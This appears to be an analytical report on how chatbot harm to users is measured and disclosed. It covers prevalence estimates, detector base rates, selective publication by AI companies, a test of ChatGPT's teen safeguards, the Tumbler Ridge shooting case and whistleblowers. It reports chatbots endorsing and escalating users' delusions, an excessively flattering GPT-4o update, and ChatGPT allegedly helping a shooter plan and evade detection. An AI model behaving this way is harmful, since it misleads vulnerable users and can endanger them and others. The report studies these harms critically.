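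The evidence that these people really suffered is better than in most collections of self-reported harm. Journalists had investigated some of the cases before referring the participants to the team, and the reporting supported what the chats described. The researchers also interviewed many participants for another study, and the participants' accounts matched their chats. But the team had no diagnoses or medical outcomes, and some histories were probably incomplete.

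These findings don't give a rate for the population. The team chose people because they had been harmed and then excluded histories without delusions, so the 15.5% describes delusional messages only within those 19 histories. The study would look the same whether chatbots had harmed 20 people or 200,000, as long as the same 19 came forward.

The study isn't fully independent either. OpenAI gave the project a gift and free use of its models, and Google also provided free use, so the researchers are company-funded academics. There is no obvious sign that the gift softened their conclusions about ChatGPT.

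Both studies describe the same process, in which a user voices a suspicion or a grand idea, the chatbot endorses it, and the user returns with a bigger one. It appeared in randomly sampled Claude conversations in one study and mostly in the histories of harmed ChatGPT users in the other. This is good evidence that the process exists and isn't limited to one company's product. Neither set of chats can show how often it ends in illness.

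### What psychiatric records add

Clinicians can observe illness directly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that Olsen and colleagues reviewed a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients who indicated that a chatbot may have played a harmful role in their mental health. Such patients have a professional assessment, which neither the Claude users nor the 19 volunteers could offer. Researchers also don't have to wait for them to answer an advertisement.

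A case still appears in the notes only if the person seeks psychiatric care, mentions the chatbot, and has a psychiatrist who thinks it worth writing down. Thirty-eight is therefore likely to be an undercount of patients whose chatbot use harmed them, although some of the 38 may have been wrong to blame it. Dividing 38 by the number of patients gives a rate among people in psychiatric care, many of whom may never have used a chatbot. To estimate the risk of using one, researchers would also need to know how many patients did so without trouble.

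### OpenAI's estimates and the problem of rare events

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that among all its weekly users, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. On that basis, 0.07% is 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

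These estimates are more than a year old, and OpenAI has since replaced the model they describe. In a later account of how ChatGPT uses context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported that safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases had improved by 39% in tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. That result doesn't update the estimated share of users in danger. OpenAI has also released its first report on teenagers' use, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

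Any such estimate depends on a detector, and even a very good detector does poorly on rare events. Suppose that 0.07% of a million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detector flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99.9% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity). These error rates are invented, since OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the rates for its own detector.

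- Of the 700 users with signs, the detector flags 630 and misses 70.
- Of the 999,300 users without signs, it wrongly flags about 999.
- The share of flags that are true is 630 / (630 + 999), or about 39%.

So a detector that is right about 99.9% of healthy users is still wrong about most of the people it flags. Small changes in specificity make an enormous difference:

| Specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true | Share of all users flagged |
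|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% | 1.06% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% | 0.16% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% | 0.07% |

The true share of users with signs is 0.07% in every row, but counting flags would give anywhere from 0.07% to 1.06%. If OpenAI's 0.07% were an uncorrected count of flags, a specificity of 99.95% would mean that 0.05% of users were flagged wrongly and the true share was only about 0.02%. At a specificity of 99.93%, false alarms could account for the whole figure. OpenAI may have corrected for this, but its announcement doesn't explain how. Mengesha and colleagues based their estimates of millions of American conversations on OpenAI's 0.15%, so any error in that figure carries over to theirs.

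People can remove false alarms by reading the flagged chats, as the Stanford-led team did for suicide and violence. Missed cases are much harder to find. In the example, the 70 missed users are among the 998,371 the detector didn't flag, so a reviewer would have to read the chats of about 14,000 of them to find one. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. When OpenAI's clinicians rated whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

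### Conversations, messages and users

Anthropic's 0.076%, from Sharma and colleagues, and OpenAI's 0.07% are close but measure different things. Anthropic's figure is a share of conversations and describes what the chatbot did, while OpenAI's is a share of users and describes the state they seemed to be in. If a chatbot responded perfectly to every user with psychosis, Anthropic's figure would fall and OpenAI's would stay the same.

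| Source | Rate | Share of what | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% | Claude conversations in one week | Replies with severe potential to distort beliefs |
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.048% | Claude conversations in one week | Signs that the user adopted a false belief |
| OpenAI | 0.07% | ChatGPT users active in a week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| OpenAI | 0.01% | ChatGPT messages | Possible signs of psychosis or mania |
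| OpenAI | 0.15% | ChatGPT users active in a week | Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent |
| OpenAI | 0.05% | ChatGPT messages | Explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent |
| *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* | 15.5% | User messages in 19 histories | Delusional thinking |

OpenAI's figures depend heavily on whether they count users or messages. For psychosis or mania, the rate per user is seven times the rate per message. For suicide, it is three times the rate per message, but the definitions also differ because only the message figure includes implicit indicators.

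Converting a harm rate from one unit to another, such as from conversations to users, requires knowing how the harm is distributed. If 1,000 users each have ten conversations a week, and ten of those 10,000 conversations are harmful, the rate per conversation is 0.1%. The rate per user is also 0.1% if all ten harmful conversations belong to one person, but 1% if they belong to ten different people. The rate per conversation is the same in both cases, even though the first suggests one person in deep trouble and the second suggests ten people who each had a bad conversation.

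In its earlier study of emotional conversations, Anthropic found no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any of its main categories, and concluded that a few heavy users weren't driving the results. That is reassuring about the sample, but it reveals less about how many such conversations each user had. If a company samples one conversation in 20, a person with 20 troubling conversations will on average appear once and look like an occasional user.

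The more messages a person sends, the more likely a detector is to flag them wrongly at least once. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, a person who sends 200 messages in a week has about a 2% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰). That is nearly 30 times OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania. A company that counts users with at least one flagged message will therefore tend to find more apparent illness among its heaviest users, even if they are no more likely to be ill.

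The share also depends on the period measured. OpenAI's weekly 0.07% would still be 0.07% over a year if the same people made it up every week, but about 3.6% of a stable group of users if it were different people each week. The yearly share is presumably somewhere in between, and a company could measure it by following accounts over time.

### Data that a company holds and data that anyone reads

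A company can store a conversation for months without anyone there knowing what is in it. This is a problem for the company-first view, which depends on companies being able to see how people use their products. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material while some users were becoming deluded. The company "was not yet searching through conversations" for self-harm or psychological distress, and it didn't see how widespread the disturbing conversations were. For a time, having the best evidence gave OpenAI little advantage over a journalist who was receiving many messages.

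Users' direct warnings to a company could also fail to reach its safety team. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the case of Allan Brooks, a user whose long exchanges with ChatGPT had led him into delusion. According to Fortune (2025), Adler found that the company replied to Brooks with advice on personalization settings and didn't pass his case to the safety team. Adler thought people hoped that humans were "catching the worst edge cases", but concluded that the human safety nets had failed in this case.

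OpenAI employs people to read chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others and can ban their accounts. For users who express suicidal intent, the company says it trains its chatbot to direct them to helplines.

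A small team alone couldn't review everyone the detector flags. The invented detector from earlier flags 0.16% of users, which would be about 1.3 million people a week on a service with 800 million weekly users. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each person and worked 40 hours a week would get through 480, so the company would need about 2,700 reviewers. It could set a stricter threshold so that there were fewer people to review, but it would then miss more of the people in danger.

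A much larger group reads chats to improve OpenAI's models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that these people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) gives an idea of the scale. A stranger may well have read a distressed user's chat, but their job was to improve the model rather than to find people it had harmed.

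Software can review far more conversations. OpenAI has described using AI judges to search millions of them for cases in which the model behaved badly, including some that users apparently hadn't noticed. This could help the company learn more of what its logs contain, but AI judges, like other detectors, have difficulty with rare events. They also need instructions about what counts as a problem, so a harm that nobody at the company has thought of can go unnoticed in the logs until a patient, a doctor or a reporter describes it.

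Company logs may no longer exist by the time researchers want to study them. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had rated to study changes over a year. Short retention protects privacy, but it means that even the company can't always examine older conversations.

### A study that could settle the matter

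A better study would start with a random sample of users, because a random sample of conversations over-represents people who chat a lot, and a sample of volunteers over-represents people with something to report. The researchers would need each person's full history over many months, including chats with other companies' products, which users could export and donate. They would then use interviews and, with permission, medical records to find out what happened to each person. The clinicians assessing these users shouldn't know what was in the chats, because it could bias their diagnoses.

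Because the harm is rare, a simple random sample of 10,000 users would include only about seven with signs of psychosis or mania. Researchers could instead invite every flagged user from a large group, along with a random selection of unflagged users, and weight the results to represent everyone. That would deal with false alarms but find few missed cases. In the example of a million users, even a one-in-ten sample of unflagged users would mean following nearly 100,000 people to find about seven of the 70 missed cases.

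Researchers could look for missed cases more easily by starting with patients whose illness clinicians had confirmed and whose chats showed signs of it. They could then ask OpenAI, with the patients' consent, whether its software had flagged each patient. If it had flagged 90 out of 100, it would probably catch between about 84% and 96% of such cases, at least among those serious enough to reach a clinic. If it had flagged only 20, OpenAI's published percentages would probably be far too low.

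To establish whether chatbots cause the illness, researchers would also need an experiment. Anthropic lists randomized trials among the work still to do, along with user interviews and analysis across several conversations. Giving people a chatbot designed to feed delusions would be unethical, but a company could add a promising safeguard for a randomly chosen half of its users and compare how many in each half fell ill. If the safeguard cut the rate from 0.07% to 0.035%, the trial would need about 67,000 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A university almost certainly couldn't recruit that many people, but a large AI company could do so within hours.

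OpenAI has already worked with an MIT lab on a much smaller study. According to the MIT Media Lab's copy of *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the study produced troubling findings about heavy users, and OpenAI's safety researchers suggested reminding users to take breaks. Some of their colleagues questioned the study's size and rigor, and the proposal stalled for months. A larger study with medical follow-up would be harder to dismiss on those grounds.

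Consent would remain a serious difficulty, because people who believe that an AI company is persecuting them, or that their chatbot is a secret companion the company might erase, may be the least willing to hand over their records. If they refused more often than others, the study would underestimate the harm. The company could at least check for this, without identifying anyone, by comparing the share of flagged users among those who agreed to take part and those who refused.

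## Whether companies publish what they learn about harm

A company that ran the study just described would still decide whether to publish the results. Nobody can directly count the findings that companies don't publish, so researchers have mostly counted what they do publish and looked for gaps.

### What companies write papers about

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Strauss and colleagues used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 of the papers as research on safety or reliability and sort them by subject. They also searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 papers for words connected with high-stakes uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

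The search matched 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%), after Strauss and colleagues credited each institution with only its share of joint papers. The companies could have closed this small difference with about 26 more matching papers, or roughly one per company per year.

How much companies publish also varies by topic. More than a third of the matching company papers concerned accuracy, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors, which paying customers are likely to notice. Without the accuracy papers, about 3% of company papers and 5% of university papers would match. Research on behavior, which includes persuasion, addictive features and flattery, made up about 0.4% of each group's papers, and no paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Commercial motives can't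 fully explain this neglect, because university researchers have no chatbot to protect, although they could fairly say that they had no data.

The same team overstated the result in a summary, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), writing that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs address only concerns that arise before release. But the 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, most of which aren't about safety.

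A keyword search also misses relevant work. The medical keywords were terms such as "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could easily have missed a paper about suicidal chatbot users. The collection ends before Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations and OpenAI's estimates of users in distress. More importantly, a count of papers would be the same for a company that ran four studies of harm and published them all as for one that ran 100 and published only the four with the mildest findings.

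Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that AI research in general became less public between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that Google DeepMind may be holding back papers for competitive reasons. If so, some findings about harm could go unpublished along with the trade secrets, even if nobody meant to hide them.

### What developers disclose about their models

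Developers often release a new model with a report on how they tested it. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 of these reports and 248 sources published after release, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They scored each source on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Scores ranged from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail for a reader to understand the result). They reflect what developers disclose about their models and how they make them, rather than harm that users have experienced.

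First-party evaluations, in which developers assess their own systems, averaged 0.77, while third-party evaluations, done by anyone else, averaged 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the method. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for the seven topics, so a study with nothing to report on a topic would rarely have been included, while a developer who skipped a topic scored 0 for it.

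Outsiders did the most thorough work on bias, harmful content and unequal performance, which they can test without the developer's help. They could learn little about moderators' working conditions or the energy a model uses, because developers hold that information and seldom share it. Only 8% of the developers' reports covered data and moderation labor. Developers have also cut back on reporting about bias and the environment. Meta, for example, reported its bias tests in detail for several early models but only vaguely for its most recent one. But the decline hasn't been steady. The average score for bias rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, though the later figure covers only 11 models.

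Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at for-profit and non-profit developers about why developers don't publish more about harm. Some gave practical reasons, such as having too few staff and no good tests for many of the topics. Others admitted that they worried about appearances. One said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said companies leave out their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad.

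The interviewee who described downplaying bias also said that developers often run such tests only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This may be the most worrying answer, because a company can't disclose the result of a test it never ran. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but the interviewees had little reason to invent them.

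Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) looked beyond the big companies in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They collected 461,181 model cards, the descriptions developers attach to their models, from the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risk, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. Most still contained the template's instruction to fill in the risks.

Rao and colleagues then compared the risks that developers did mention with 869 events in the AI Incident Database, using a language model to sort both into the same categories:

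| Type of risk or harm | Share of developers' stated risks | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers wrote mostly about how a model can fail by itself and seldom about what people might do with it. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Academic researchers came closer to matching the incidents on malicious use, which accounted for 17% of the risks they described, but they gave misinformation even less attention than developers did.

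This is weak evidence of concealment. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and many developers there adapt somebody else's model and have no records of how people use it. The incident database relies on news stories, and reporters are more likely to cover a deepfake scam than a mislabeled photograph. The copied risk sections suggest that most developers had given harm too little thought, not that they were hiding it.

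### How findings get lost or distorted

Companies that do study harm can still leave the public with a false impression. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how companies can withhold studies, publish only the favorable ones, or design them so that an unwelcome result is unlikely.

Meta is their main example of a company burying evidence of harm. Four of its employees gave Congress documents showing that staff were worried as early as 2017 about children lying about their ages to use virtual reality products meant for older people. The four allege that Meta deleted and edited evidence of harm to children. They also allege that its lawyers, to avoid trouble with regulators, advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using the headsets. Meta's reply about minors' privacy answers the allegation about deleting and editing evidence better than the one about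 legal advice. If the lawyers did give that advice, it would have kept evidence from the public more effectively than burying a study, because there would be no findings to leak.

Earlier leaks from the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen revealed extensive internal research into the effects of Meta's platforms, including harm to teenagers' mental health from Instagram. To settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion and limit teenagers' use of the platforms, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A company may settle because it fears the evidence, the cost of a trial or an unpredictable jury, so the payment doesn't establish that the claims were true or that Meta hid what its researchers knew.

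How much a company's silence should worry people depends on how often it investigates. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a product does serious harm, and that a company always gets the right answer when it studies the question. It publishes 80% of its reassuring results and 20% of its alarming ones. If it studies half of its products, it will say nothing about 90% of the harmful ones (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 60% of the harmless ones (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Someone who hears nothing about a product should then put the chance of harm at 39%:

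0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39

If the company studies all its products, it will say nothing about 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones, and the chance that a product it says nothing about is harmful rises to 63%. On these invented numbers, silence from a company with complete logs and a large research staff is a worse sign than silence from a start-up that has never studied its products.

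As an example of selective publication, Bak-Coleman and colleagues list Meta's papers on how Facebook helps grieving people, improves well-being, reduces inequality and gets people to vote. Each finding may be true, but together they make a very one-sided record. The Facebook paper on banning several key accounts at once has another weakness. Facebook banned the accounts in response to a rise in hate speech during protests in 2020, and hate speech then fell on all platforms, so almost anything the company did at the peak would have appeared to work.

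Design choices can be harder to spot. Meta's significance threshold of 0.1 for benefits to well-being was much looser than the corrected threshold in the joint research on harm to the 2020 election, and its 0.05 threshold for benefits to voter turnout fell in between. Such differences matter a great deal when an effect is modest. If the true effect is twice the standard error, a study will detect it 64% of the time with a threshold of 0.1 and 52% of the time with 0.05. A simple correction for ten outcomes lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, which reduces the detection rate to 21%. A benefit tested at 0.1 would therefore be detected about three times as often as a harm of the same size tested at 0.005.

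What researchers choose to measure can have a similar effect. When Twitter, now X, studied whether fact-checking notes written by users could slow misinformation, its researchers measured only how people behaved after a note appeared. The notes did reduce engagement from then on, but most of the sharing had already happened. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that the researchers would have reached a very different conclusion if they had counted sharing both before and after the note.

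Scientists often guard against such choices by declaring a study's design before they collect the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues doubt this is enough, because a social media company can try several designs in private and then declare the one most likely to give the result it wants.

### Bad news that companies have published

Companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that led to headlines such as ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. OpenAI also admitted that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help such as crisis lines 9% of the time, ABC7 Bay Area reported. No outsider could have produced these figures, and OpenAI could have kept them to itself. Anthropic has also published its finding that some of the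 conversations most likely to distort users' beliefs were unusually popular with those users.

A company's admissions usually deserve more trust than its reassurances, because it has little to gain from exaggerating its own problems. But OpenAI did have something to gain from the timing of its estimates. It was facing lawsuits over teenage suicides, and it announced at the same time that an updated model gave far fewer bad replies. The estimates are still valuable, but their release doesn't show that OpenAI would have published them without a solution to announce.

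OpenAI was also frank about an update to GPT-4o in the spring of 2025 that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. In a post-mortem quoted by the AI Disclosures Project, the company acknowledged that it had relied on favorable A/B tests over the doubts of expert testers. It added that "we also didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy", the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The project blames commercial pressure, while the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers the episode an honest technical mistake. On either account, OpenAI hadn't been measuring the problem, so it had no bad result to withhold.

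Company researchers criticize their industry too. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review led by Microsoft researchers, examined 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. It found that awareness of responsible AI had grown, but that workers often lacked the training and support from their employers to put it into practice. The conclusion is candid, but criticism of a whole industry harms Microsoft less than a damaging finding about one of its own products would.

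In a New York Times essay in October 2025, Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the case of Allan Brooks, called on OpenAI to report its mental health figures on a regular schedule. A schedule takes away the company's choice of when to publish. If the true rate of harm never changed but each quarter's estimate moved up or down by chance, a company that published only after a fall would seem to make steady progress.

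### OpenAI's teen report and an outside test

On October 7, 2026, OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Geo News reports that teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on it on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without stopping. Users took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* presented early findings alongside a new college planning tool. In July, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) had reported that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT used it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a single week.

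These figures may well be accurate, but readers can learn little about harm from them. A small group can be in trouble even when the average looks fine, and on a service with 10 million teenage users, 2% would be 200,000 people. A teenager who asks ChatGPT one algebra question and spends the rest of the week confiding in it counts among the nine in ten. Many chats would have ended within five minutes without a reminder, so only a randomized experiment could show whether the reminders work.

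The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published the same day, was much less flattering. The institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. OpenAI had promised that this version would notify parents about dangerous chats. Testers posing as teenagers talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the testers continued for 15 minutes, then 30, then an hour.

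Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute suspects that alerts depend on a user's history rather than the seriousness of a message. ChatGPT also failed to give more than one in four of the referrals to crisis help that the testers considered necessary. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play. Tom Siegel, the institute's director, also thought ChatGPT's answers in crisis situations had improved, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

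OpenAI objected that the testers hadn't waited the several hours it takes to activate the link between a teenager's account and a parent's. Siegel replied that several of the accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts.

The strength of the test depends on how many accounts were ready. If 13 were ready and none produced an alert, the true alert rate could still be as high as about 21% with 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/13)). If only four were ready, it could be as high as 53%. Even at that rate, almost half of such conversations would trigger no warning, so OpenAI's objection weakens the test but doesn't show that the alerts are reliable.

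The dispute also revealed the delay, which Siegel called "new information". A parent who linked the accounts in the middle of a crisis would get no alerts for the first few hours. OpenAI presumably has records of when each test account became active and whether its software flagged the conversations, and could resolve much of the disagreement by releasing them. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the institute asked how well the guardrails work in practice. OpenAI could begin to answer by publishing the number of alerts it has sent and an estimate of how many it should have sent.

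The institute isn't fully independent, because some of its funders make technologies it evaluates. It says it keeps complete editorial control, and it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Its test is good evidence that the alerts were unreliable, but the testers were adults following a plan, so it doesn't measure how many real teenagers went without help.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

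A company can also keep a warning about one person to itself. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot dead five students and a teacher at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and wounded more than two dozen others, according to Canadian authorities cited in CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*. The authorities said she also killed her mother and 11-year-old brother that day. She then killed herself.

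Eight months before Van Rootselaar carried out a school shooting in Canada, OpenAI's automated systems flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", and the company closed it. According to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026), OpenAI didn't alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for this in April. Court documents show that Van Rootselaar opened a second account on the same device and kept talking to ChatGPT.

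Much of the rest comes from lawsuits. People who were at the shooting have filed more than 30 complaints against OpenAI and Altman, and one federal judge will hear them together. The plaintiffs allege that company executives reviewed the flag and declined to warn Canadian officials, and that ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar plan the attack and avoid detection. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the combined case, citing users' constitutional right to receive information and ideas. It told NPR it remains committed to working with governments and the police.

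The filings quote ChatGPT's messages directly, which makes them stronger evidence than a witness's memory. But lawyers for one side chose the quotations, and even an accurate quotation can mislead without the surrounding conversation.

No one can know whether a warning would have prevented the shooting. Local police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns, so a report from OpenAI might have meant more to them than to officers who had never heard of her. A company can't sensibly report everyone its software flags, because many flags are false, but OpenAI considered the evidence in this case serious enough to close the account.

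A journalist and then the courts made the conversations public. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that in September, the American reporter who first revealed some of them was still waiting for answers from OpenAI. The December court filings quoted unredacted conversations for the first time. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to publish a user's chats itself, such as privacy and the police investigation. To judge whether its silence before the attack was an exception, outsiders would need to know how many accounts it had closed for apparent plans of violence, how many of those it had reported, and what the other users went on to do.

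### A register of internal studies

A register of internal studies would let outsiders compare what a company finds with what it publishes. Medical researchers already register many clinical trials before enrolling patients, partly so that people will notice if disappointing results go unpublished. An AI company could do the same for its studies of harm to users. Before anyone saw the results, its staff would record the question, the data, the outcome they planned to measure and the threshold they would accept. An outside body would keep the entry confidential for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and then publish it with a short statement of the result.

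Suppose a company registered 40 studies, of which 30 had reassuring results and 10 had alarming ones. If it published 27 of the reassuring studies and three of the alarming ones, someone who read only the published papers would think that one study in ten had found a problem, when the true figure was one in four. With the register, they could also see that the company had published 90% of its reassuring studies and 30% of its alarming ones. Similar percentages for the two groups would be strong evidence against selective publication.

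The register would need to define what counts as a study, because large technology companies run A/B tests constantly and an entry for every change to a button would bury the important studies. It would also have to include private pilots, or a company could still try several designs and register only its favorite. Lawsuits could provide a check on honesty, because any study of harm that emerged in court but was missing from the register would show that the company had broken the rules.

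Companies would worry that each alarming entry would invite another lawsuit. Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for developers who report in good faith. This protection should cover only the disclosure, because otherwise a company could escape liability for a harm by registering a study of it.

A register of studies can't include a study that lawyers advised researchers not to start. To fill that gap, a company would need to measure a fixed list of harms on a schedule, as Adler proposed for mental health, regardless of what it expected to find. A register would also have missed the warning about Van Rootselaar's account, because it would list only studies and the warning was about a single user.

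## When employees speak out on their own

Employees may know about studies their company never started and warnings it never passed on. An employee who speaks without permission can reveal bad news her company would have withheld. But no reviewer has checked her account, and she may be unable to show anyone the data behind it.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) helps people in the industry who are considering speaking out and collects the stories of those who have. One story concerns OpenAI's research on the economic effects of AI. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, four people told WIRED that the company had become more guarded about publishing unwelcome results, which a count of its published papers could not have shown. At least two researchers quit, and one of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote that his team risked becoming a "de facto advocacy arm".

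### From internal complaint to public resignation

Most of these people first complain to their employer, as did four of the six named whistleblowers in AIWI's collection. An internal complaint carries little legal risk because the evidence stays in the company, but managers learn who is unhappy. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking Google about a censored search engine it was secretly building for the Chinese government, and then resigned. Timnit Gebru had her manager's approval to publish research on the risks of language models, but Google executives blocked the paper and pushed her out, according to AIWI. Google said at the time that she had resigned.

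Retaliation can be hard to tell from an ordinary departure. Tech Brew (2026) noted that one woman left right after opposing a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raising concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. The timing is suspicious but isn't enough to establish why she left.

An employee who can't resolve a concern internally can go to a regulator. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That protection doesn't cover giving the secret to a newspaper or copying files indiscriminately. Users' chats are especially awkward evidence because they contain private details about people who never agreed to help. It is often safest for an employee to tell the regulator what she remembers seeing, including dates and document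 names, so that officials can demand the originals.

Journalists can publish a story even if the company broke no law, but an employee who talks to them has much less legal protection and has to hope that nobody identifies her. According to a report based on a single anonymous source, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have seen leaked information.

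In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, replied that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the kind of information these three had mishandled matters a great deal. Without knowing that, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting its technology or punishing people who had tried to raise a concern.

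Resigning in public costs an employee their salary and any shares that haven't vested, or become fully theirs. Departing OpenAI staff also risked losing vested shares if they didn't sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company. Such an agreement can stop someone from criticizing a product even on the basis of public facts, which a confidentiality agreement doesn't cover. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he stood to lose about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI cites a post on the forum LessWrong that claimed such terms had bound more than 500 former employees for life. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

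Employees who go to court can also gain little, even if they win. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, which then put him under surveillance and penalized him, according to AIWI. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but was still unemployed when AIWI published his story.

### What 22 cases can show

AIWI found more than 70 whistleblowing cases and has published 22 of them, six with named people and 16 with anonymous sources. It reports that all six named cases affected the company.

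| Person | Company | Concern | What followed, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Google | Suppressed research on language models | Changes to Google's AI ethics work and an inquiry from Congress |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook (now Meta) | Algorithms that spread harmful content | Influence on online safety laws in the EU and UK |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Violent and sexualized images from an AI tool | Updated safety features |
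| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Suppressed knowledge of AI risks | Influence on California's SB 53 |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Safety of its driver-assistance system | Contribution to a recall of 2 million vehicles |
| Jack Poulson | Google | Censored search engine for China | An end to the project |

The 100% success rate is very weak evidence of an employee's chances of success. AIWI counts public or regulatory scrutiny as an effect on the company, and a case has to attract scrutiny before AIWI can find it. The sample is also very small. Even if the six cases were chosen at random, six successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 61% (0.05^(1/6), with 95% confidence).

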